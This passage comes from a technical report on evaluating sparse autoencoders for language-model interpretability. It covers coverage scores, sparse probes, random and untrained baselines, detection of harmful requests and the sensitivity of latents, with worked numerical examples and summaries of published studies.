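No published study appears to have repeated the frequency test on an open language model. The closest is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on each of two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector.

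Their work starts from a theory. Suppose the model builds its vectors from a fixed set of true features, only a few of which are active in any text. Rank the features from most to least common and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which the $i$th is active. Under further assumptions, including that no two features always occur together, a well-trained SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity recovers every feature for which

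$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. In other words, a feature is certain to be recovered if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the top $m$.

This supports the idea that wider dictionaries cover rarer features, but it doesn't give the $1/N$ rule. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the sum on the right shrinks roughly as $m^{1-\alpha}$, which matches $1/m$ only when $\alpha = 2$. Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where the theorem guarantees very little. In simulations, however, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

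They also tested the SAEs on labelled word prefixes, places and biological species, each arranged from general to specific. They chose the best latent for each label on one part of the data and measured its F1 on another. Average F1 generally rose with width, and at every level of detail it was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. There were exceptions, such as the best latent for the prefix "a", which got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved. These results agree with the direction of the frequency rule but don't test it, because the experiment compared levels of detail, not common and rare labels.

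Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. This is further evidence that an SAE's training data affects which features it learns. Some of the mismatch has other causes, since earlier studies found that SAEs trained on the same text with different random seeds also learn somewhat different features.

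### Scoring every latent against labelled data

With labelled data, a program can score every latent against every concept, so there is no need for a top-five cut-off or a human reader. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, define coverage as the average, over all concepts, of the best F1 that any latent achieves:

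$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{t}\,\max_{j}\, F_1(j, t, c)$$

Here latent $j$ counts as firing when its activation is more than a fraction $t$ of its highest activation in the data. Karvonen and colleagues tried values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The formula as written allows a different $t$ for each concept, but their description suggests that they chose one for the whole SAE. Evaluators should say which they do, since choosing $t$ separately for each concept can only raise the score.

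The alternative is the threshold version of coverage described earlier, which counts the concepts whose best latent reaches a set score. A common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same probability Benson and colleagues used to match latents to map classes, with ties between an example and a non-example counting as half.

F1 and AUROC can differ, as the invented passage from earlier shows. It has 1,000 tokens, including 50 commas, 40 full stops and 10 question marks. Suppose an SAE has three latents, each with a constant activation whenever it fires. Latent A fires on every comma and nothing else. Latent B fires on every full stop and question mark. Latent C fires on 8 question marks and 12 question words such as "why". Each cell gives F1, then AUROC.

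| Concept | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.53 |
| Comma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.49 |
| Full stop | 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.49 |
| Question mark | 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.98 | 0.53 / 0.89 |

The best F1 scores are 0.67, 1.00, 0.89 and 0.53, so coverage by the best-F1 formula is 0.77. Three of the four concepts are covered at an AUROC threshold of 0.9, and two are covered at an F1 threshold of 0.8.

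AUROC and F1 give different results for question marks. Latent B has an AUROC of 0.98 because it fires on all 10 question marks and on only 40 of the other 990 tokens. But those 40 false firings outnumber the correct ones four to one, so its F1 is only 0.33. Most concepts are rare in natural text, so AUROC can make a latent look much better than it would be at detecting a concept. F1 or precision is safer for judging a detector.

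Both measures also let one latent count for several concepts. In the table, latent A is the best match for commas and ties for the best match for punctuation. If each latent could match only one concept, the highest possible average F1 would fall from 0.77 to 0.61.

### Coverage in board-game models

Karvonen and colleagues applied their formula to small language models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. A program can work out the exact position after every move, so the labels are essentially perfect and no one has to write them by hand. The main set of concepts had 768 for chess, one for each type and colour of piece on each square, and 128 for Othello.

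The best SAE had a coverage of 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes on the original activations scored 0.98 and 0.99. Linear classifiers could therefore recover the board state almost perfectly from the models' activations, but the best single latents were mediocre detectors of individual pieces.

Many latents responded to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a latent fires, the pawn is nearly always on e4, but the latent doesn't fire when the pawn is there without the knight. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also predicted that a piece was present whenever any latent with at least 95% precision for that piece fired. This method scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, so most of the missing information was spread over several latents.

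SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but the larger ones had better coverage. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers chose the concepts and that the results may not carry over to other kinds of model. Natural language has no equivalent set of rules for generating perfect labels.

### How much of the score is chance

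The best match among many latents will always score above zero, so the score needs a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on copies of their chess and Othello models with random weights. Coverage of piece positions fell to 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello. For some broader chess concepts, however, the random model did almost as well as the trained one.

| Chess concept | Linear probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random model |
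|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture (a special pawn move) is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The latent for "player has a queen" scores 0.96, but a latent from the random model scores 0.93. Players usually still have their queens early in the game, so a latent that tracks the move number can score well. The en passant latent is much better evidence that the SAE found something the model had learned.

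Common concepts also have a high minimum F1. If a concept is true in a share $p$ of cases, a latent that always fires has a precision of $p$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. When $p$ is 0.35, this F1 is 0.52.

A wider dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that, on image models, even untrained SAEs scored higher as they got wider. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score. After this correction, the widest SAE did not always score best. On bird photographs, the scores of BatchTopK SAEs peaked at 512 latents and then declined.

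A random-weights model shows how much of the score comes from simple patterns in the input, and an untrained SAE shows how much comes from having many latents to choose from. Benson and colleagues used another control, an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random while its encoder was trained. Each of its latents matched few groups of concepts, as in the fully trained SAEs, so that specificity came from sparsity and not from learning the right directions.

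### Matching a concept to a group of latents

Scoring groups of latents avoids penalising a dictionary for splitting a concept. In the example above, latents A and B together have an F1 of 1.00 for punctuation.

Klotz and colleagues build such groups one latent at a time. They pick the latent that best matches the concept, remove the examples it detects, and pick the latent that best matches the rest, stopping when another latent would no longer raise F1. They treat the concept as present if any latent in the group fires. They recommend choosing each latent with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because later latents can catch missed examples but can't undo a false firing.

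Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. On the bird photographs, the groups still did much worse than linear probes trained on the original image vectors.

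## Testing coverage with sparse probes

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only a few latents. Like Klotz and colleagues' groups of latents, it can show that a dictionary covers a concept even when several latents share it. But it learns a weight for each latent from labelled text instead of counting any firing as a detection. *SAEBench* based its version on work by Gurnee and colleagues, who used sparse probes in 2023 to find neurons that respond to particular contexts.

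### The procedure

The evaluator collects positive and negative examples of a concept and chooses a number of latents, $k$. The steps are then:

1. Run each text through the language model and the SAE, and record every latent's activation.
2. Pool the activations so that each text has one number per latent, such as the latent's maximum or its value on the last token.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between the positive and negative training examples.
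4. Keep the top $k$.
5. Fit a logistic regression on those $k$ numbers.
6. Score the result on texts that played no part in steps 3 to 5.

Let $z_{j,i}$ be the pooled activation of latent $i$ on example $j$, and let $m_i^{+}$ and $m_i^{-}$ be that latent's averages over the positive and the negative training examples. The ranking score in step 3 is

$$\Delta_i = \left|m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\right|$$

and the logistic regression in step 5 estimates the probability that example $j$ is positive as

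$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_{i\in I} w_i z_{j,i}\big)},$$

where $I$ is the set of $k$ chosen latents and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$.

The ranking can pick the wrong latents because it depends on how strongly they fire. For example, a balanced set might contain 100 punctuation tokens, 50 of them commas, and 100 other tokens. The split dictionary from earlier has one latent each for commas, full stops and question marks. If the comma latent fires at strength 1 on only the 50 commas, its score is 0.5. Another latent that fires at strength 20 on four punctuation tokens and one non-punctuation token scores 0.6. With $k=1$, the procedure would choose that latent and classify about 52% of the tokens correctly, whereas the comma latent would classify 75% correctly.

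Instead of steps 3 and 4, the evaluator can fit a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The evaluator adjusts the penalty until about $k$ weights are nonzero, then refits on those latents without the penalty. This chooses the latents jointly, so it is less likely to pick several that duplicate one another. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report on detecting harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried both methods and got similar results.

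### What the choice of k tests

With $k=1$, the probe succeeds only if a single latent separates the positive examples from the negative ones. With a larger $k$, a small group of latents can separate them together. On the balanced punctuation set, the split dictionary scores 75% with its best latent, 95% with its best two and 100% with all three. A dictionary with one latent for all punctuation would score 100% at $k=1$. Splitting therefore lowers the score at $k=1$ but doesn't change it at $k=3$. Researchers also commonly use a jump in F1 when $k$ increases by one to count splits.

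*SAEBench* tests $k$ at 1, 2 and 5 but concentrates on 1, because people find a dictionary easiest to read when each concept has its own latent. It also notes that a model may spread a concept over several latents, in which case a larger $k$ better indicates what the model represents.

At much larger values of $k$, the probe tests whether the information is present at all. A useful control is to fit the same probe on $k$ entries of the original activation vector, or on $k$ random latents.

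Even at $k=1$, a probe can score well using a latent that also responds to things other than the concept. If the task is to separate sports stories from other news, a latent that fires on both sports and board games could score perfectly, as long as none of the other stories is about board games.

### Two suites of labelled tasks

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* skips the ranking step and fits a separate logistic regression on every latent. For each task, it records the lowest loss that any latent achieves:

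$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w a_i+b)}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $a_i$ is latent $i$'s value before the SAE sets any values to zero. The final score, called the probe loss, is the average over 61 yes-or-no tasks, and lower is better.

For comparison, always predicting a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.693. The best individual dimensions of GPT-4's original activation vectors averaged a loss of 0.600, and the SAEs trained on GPT-4 had lower losses. On GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally had a lower probe loss. Letting more latents fire per token also lowered the loss up to a point, but the loss was higher at 512 active latents, when many latents fired very often.

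Using $a_i$ instead of the final activation makes this a weak test of whether a latent fires on the concept. In a TopK SAE, a latent could get a very low probe loss without ever firing, if its $a_i$ were slightly higher on every positive example than on any negative one but never ranked in the top $k$. The formula also has no separate test set. Replications should choose the latent on one part of the data and score it on another, especially with a dictionary of 16 million latents.

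The choice of tasks also affects how to interpret the average. Of the 61 tasks, 21 concern a fixed phrase such as "credit card" or "blood pressure" and nine identify a European language, so these two kinds make up almost half of the score. Other tasks involve moral judgements or the right answers to common-sense questions, and there is little reason to expect a single latent to represent either. The paper calls the metric "quite noisy" and says that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

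*SAEBench* uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, all 128 tokens long. The tasks include classifying the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news stories and the programming language of code. The scores take little computation because the evaluator can store the model's activations once and reuse them for every SAE.

Among the benchmark's SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents per token had the best single-latent probing scores, but other designs beat the ReLU SAEs on five of the eight metrics, including absorption. A dictionary can therefore do well on these broad probing tasks and still have latents that miss some of their cases, so a probe score needs other measures beside it.

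Both suites mostly test properties of whole texts, so a dictionary could score well on them and still lack latents for most London boroughs or chemical elements.

### A comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether probes on SAE latents can do anything that ordinary probes cannot. They expected SAE probes to perform worse when clean, balanced data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. But they thought a small set of meaningful latents might help when the data was poor, by giving a classifier fewer irrelevant patterns to learn.

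The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some tasks were simple, such as finding the phrase "living room", while others were meant to be hard, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family as Gemma-2-2B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, read at the last token of the prompt. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

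In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone choosing a probe for each dataset. They picked the ordinary probe with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. Any change in test AUROC measures the benefit of having SAE probes available. Choosing by test AUROC instead would have favoured whichever method scored well by chance.

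With ample, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Results were no better under the harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
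| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | A 128-latent probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test text, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The procedure chose SAE probes fairly often, for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but they didn't raise average performance. The results for very small training sets are less clear because many methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE. Some of those choices are therefore weak evidence that the SAE probe looked better. However, SAE probes also did worse on average when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary one. In a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again gave no average gain when data was scarce, imbalanced or noisy.

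How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. Probes on SAE latents at the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account by the paper's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes a recurring pattern in which encouraging results for SAEs mostly disappeared once they had built a stronger baseline.

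These results measure usefulness and bear on coverage only indirectly, because an SAE probe can lose to an ordinary probe even when the dictionary has a good latent for the concept. The shifted data is more informative because it shows how much of a concept a latent covers. One latent detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. When they then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. A coverage test in English would have recorded a nearly perfect match for the concept of a living room, even though the latent was mostly detecting an English phrase.

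Latents with no real connection to the task explained less of the failure. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then kept only the top one. On the shifted data, this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 for two tasks and did not help for a third. The gains were far smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

### Finding where a concept was lost

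When a sparse probe fails, the concept may be missing from the model, missing from the SAE, or spread over too many latents. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by training the same kind of probe on the same labels with four inputs: the original activation $x$, the latents $z$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.

| Probe on $x$ | Probe on $\hat{x}$ | Probe on $e$ | Likely explanation |
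|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model has no linearly readable version of the concept at this layer, or the labels or pooling are poor |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The SAE preserved the concept |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The SAE preserved the concept but left part of the signal in the error |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The SAE dropped the concept |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The concept is readable only when the reconstruction and error are added together |

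The third row shows why probing the error alone can be misleading. Suppose the concept adds 10 units along some direction and the SAE reconstructs 8 of them. The other 2 are in the error, and a probe may detect them easily because it can compensate for a weak signal with a large weight. Success on the error points to a lost concept only if the probe on the reconstruction fails.

The last row can occur when the SAE adds noise. For example, a concept might add 1 unit along a direction in $x$, and the active latents might reproduce that unit but also add a random amount between −10 and 10. The error then contains the opposite of that random amount, so the noise cancels when $\hat{x}$ and the error are added. The signal is clear in $x$, but the noise hides it in $\hat{x}$, and the error contains only noise.

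If the reconstruction contains the concept, the next step is to see how many latents a probe needs. Success with one latent suggests a latent for the concept, success with five suggests a small group, and success only with hundreds means the concept is spread widely. A probe on all the latents should be able to match one on the reconstruction, because $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the latents. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$,

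$$w\cdot\hat{x}+c = (w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+c)+\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i,$$

so giving each latent the weight $w\cdot d_i$ reproduces the probe exactly. This holds for single tokens and for averages over tokens, but not when the evaluator takes each latent's maximum. If the probe on $\hat{x}$ succeeds and the one on all the latents fails, the usual cause is overfitting, since there are far more weights to learn.

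### What the error contains

In large models, the error appears to be far from random. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs trained on two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on about 97,000 more. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The main reason was not that the SAE reconstructed the right directions too weakly. They concluded that an SAE can largely fail to learn large linear parts of the activation space.

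They then divided the error into the part the map predicted and the rest, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the unpredicted part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents. This suggests that the predictable part contains more of the features the original SAE hadn't learned, so a missing concept is more likely to be there. But these experiments didn't test for named concepts, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the error contains, say, medical topics still has to train a probe for them.

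Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If a concept occurs mainly in text that a small SAE reconstructs badly, a wider SAE may also reconstruct that text badly.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers one reason why extra width might not help. Some features may vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and an SAE can reduce its loss by giving each small arc its own latent. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind used so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. A sparse probe for the whole circle would also improve slowly as $k$ grew, since each latent would cover only one arc. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In some of their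 more varied artificial examples, adding latents to a continuous feature soon stopped reducing the loss, which would leave more latents for rare features.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes on the reconstruction to investigate a practical failure. They wanted to detect when a user was asking a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, for something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested generalisation on another 3,850 from different datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals, that were not in the training data. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

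An ordinary linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training set and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on similar test prompts, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better than the ordinary probe there. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

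The next table shows how much performance fell when they trained a probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation.

| SAE | Training data | Similar test data | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On similar data, the reconstruction seems to have preserved nearly everything the probe needed. On the new prompts, the loss was about 27 times as large for the original SAE and about 16 times as large for the further trained one, and AUROC fell to roughly 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. An evaluator who compared $x$ with $\hat{x}$ only on similar data would have missed this degradation.

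The reconstruction test doesn't explain the whole failure, and Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. The SAE may lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent, or its latents may represent them in a muddled way. It may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't stop it from relying on them. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would have no small group of latents for it. The lower scores on the reconstruction support the idea that some information is missing, but can't rule out the other causes.

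Harmful intent may not be a simple concept, and the same concern applies to every task suite. People find categories like "front-page headline" and "harmful request" useful, but a model may have no single feature for either. A low score at $k=1$ on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is missing a feature.

### High scores without coverage

A sparse probe can also succeed when the dictionary has no latent for the concept, because some other property separates the labelled examples. The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues provide several cases, all involving single latents:

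| Task | What the latent seems to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Is this historical figure male? | References to women | 0.89 |
| Did AI write this text? | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 |
| Is this question about causes? | Questions, especially ones starting with "Why" | 0.95 |
| Is this message spam? | Language about text messaging | 0.91 |
| Is this news story in a given category? (three tasks) | The length of the text | 0.99 |

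In the AI-text dataset, AI writing more often ended with a full stop and human writing with a space. For the news stories, one latent scored between 0.988 and 0.991 on three categories. Its automatic description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the examples by length. A coverage test with a threshold of 0.95 would have counted all three categories as covered.

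Such a match may not hold on different text. In the living-room experiment, a latent described as detecting technical terms in computing and engineering had an AUROC of 0.92 in English but 0.45 on the French sentences, slightly worse than guessing.

Another problem is that a probe can give the latent for women a negative weight and predict "male" when the latent is inactive. This works on a list that contains only people, but in ordinary text the latent is also inactive on tables, weather reports and anything else unrelated to women.

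Training also chooses the activation level at which the probe says yes. With one latent and a positive weight, the predicted probability passes one half when

$$z > -\frac{b}{w}.$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on all 100 punctuation tokens in the 1,000-token passage, 0.5 on 270 of the other 900, and 0 on the rest. A probe with a cut-off between 0.5 and 5 can classify every token correctly. But a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the latent fires would have a precision of 100 out of 370, or 0.27. A good probe score shows that some cut-off works on the labelled data, but anyone who wants to read the latent directly needs to know that cut-off.

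It is therefore worth following a good probe score with three checks:

- Read text on which the chosen latents fire, including weak firings, and look for properties unrelated to the concept.
- Repeat the test on examples matched for length, ending and source, and on text that expresses the concept differently, such as translations.
- Measure precision and recall on running text, using the firing threshold that the latent will have in practice.

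Low scores can be misleading too, because the labels may be wrong. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed examples, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than either a 128-latent probe or an ordinary probe did, probably because the two probes had learned some of the dataset's errors.

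### The case for SAEs without labels

To train an ordinary probe, someone must think of a concept and label examples of it, and the probe then finds only that concept. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Sparse-probe scores can't measure this benefit, because every task starts with a labelled concept.

In the harmful-request project, one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so any classifier could have used punctuation as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone, unless they had read through the data. The cleaning probably helped the ordinary probes too, so the final scores understate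 what the SAE contributed.

Ordinary methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary AI-text classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the work considerably easier with SAEs, because tools and descriptions of latents already exist for them. They also think the ordinary method would fail if the misleading pattern were only the second or third most important, because a single classifier combines all its evidence into one score.

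Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, a report on detecting personal information, defends SAEs on different grounds. It argues that most published comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data similar to the training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the criticism fits the two main studies poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels and used test data that differed from the training data, and Smith and colleagues tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

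The argument about discovery is stronger, but so far it rests mostly on anecdotes. Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of their results, but they still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Subhash and Josh suggest that a benchmark requiring a lot of interpretability work in a short time might favour SAEs. In one version, researchers would hide known faults in a dataset and compare how many of them people find with an SAE and with ordinary probes.

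## Measuring how often a latent misses its own concept

Sparse probes need a labelled concept. Without labels, evaluators usually judge a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Those texts show the latent's precision but not its recall, because they exclude every text on which it does not fire. If a latent for London boroughs fired on Camden and Hackney but never on Barnet, evaluators would not see the error.

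### Why a good description score doesn't mean good recall

Automated description scores have much the same weakness. One language model reads some of a latent's activating passages and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. In *SAEBench*, the second model reads 14 passages: two with the latent's highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same procedure and gives the passage length as 21 tokens. A random passage that short rarely contains any particular concept.

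Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the latent fires on only half of those passages. A random passage then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a missed case, so the ten random passages include a missed case in only about 0.5% of tests. In the other tests, a latent with a recall of 0.5 can get a perfect score.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of test as measuring the precision and recall of the description. The description's precision is the share of matching passages on which the latent fires, which is also the latent's recall. The test would estimate this share correctly only if the passages came in their natural proportions. In the example, the true value is 0.5, but a test with four activating passages and ten random ones would put it at almost exactly 1. *DECODE* (2026) also contrasts activating examples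 with randomly sampled text, so its scores should have the same problem.

Some scores barely test the description because the passages have marks on the tokens where the latent supposedly fired. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, on one set of items, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979. This worked without the description because the activating passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest firing. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes leaving descriptions out and checking whether a latent's activating texts resemble one another. That removes one source of error but still doesn't reveal the similar texts that the latent missed.

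### Writing new text for a latent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses directly. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on new text resembling the text that already activates it. They measured it in four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate the latent, and keep 15: the 10 strongest and 5 sampled in proportion to activation. Each has up to 10 tokens on either side of the activating token.
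2. Show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new ones that keep what the examples share and vary in the same ways.
3. Run ten new passages through the language model and the SAE.
4. Count the share of them on which the latent fires.

For new passages $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$, the sensitivity of latent $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{t \in x_j} z_i(t) > 0\Big],$$

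where $z_i(t)$ is the latent's activation on token $t$. The prompt contained no description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues excluded latents with too few activating passages and those that fired on less than 90% of their own shortened passages. Without the second rule, a latent that needs a long context would look insensitive only because the passages were short. Across 112 SAEs from *SAEBench*, this rule raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The published averages therefore describe latents that respond to short, local context, and may be too high for a whole dictionary.

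The most detailed results are for a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about 1 million latents, where 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents passed both filters. Most had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the description score and −0.06 with how often the latent fired. The filters had removed the rarest latents, so the second correlation does not cover them.

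Of the 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have scored low by chance, but chance can hardly explain the 23 scores of 0.2 or less.

Some of these misses could be due to poorly generated text, so Tian and colleagues had people rate 102 passages against a latent's activating examples. The raters, who included at least one author, couldn't see where each passage came from.

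| Passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the latent, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real activating passage | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The gap between 79% and 83% amounts to about one passage in 24, so most of the misses seem to be real. The generated text had one visible fault. In about 30% of the passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the latent, and these passages failed more often. This fault may account for three of the eight latents that had a high description score but a sensitivity of zero.

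Wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about 1 million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The trend remained after an adjustment for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is meant to counter the problems of large dictionaries. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

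A serious limitation of the method is that it can overlook a kind of case that a latent always misses. For example, the absorbed punctuation latent from the start of the report never fires on question marks. Its activating passages contain only commas and full stops, and the generator's prompt rules out new kinds of variation. The new passages would therefore also contain only commas and full stops, and the latent would have a sensitivity of 1. Finding the missing question marks requires a labelled concept or someone who thinks to try them.

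### When other latents take the available slots

In a TopK SAE, a latent can fail to fire because other latents score higher. Suppose the SAE keeps the three highest scores on each input, and on one sentence the top four are 5.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The third latent fires. In a paraphrase, its score drops to 1.95 while the fourth latent's rises to 2.0, so the third latent no longer fires even though its own score fell by only 0.05.

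In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and checked the paraphrases by hand. For each text, they averaged the model's activations into one vector. Sensitivity here means the share of latents active on the original text that stay active on its paraphrase. The table covers rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of vectors.

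| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents, $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Surprisingly, sensitivity fell when more latents could be active, while width had little effect. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to more latents scoring close to the cut-off. The last latent selected and the first one rejected had scores within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts at $k=32$ and on 54% at $k=128$. In the widest SAE at $k=128$, the active latents closest to the cut-off became inactive in 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

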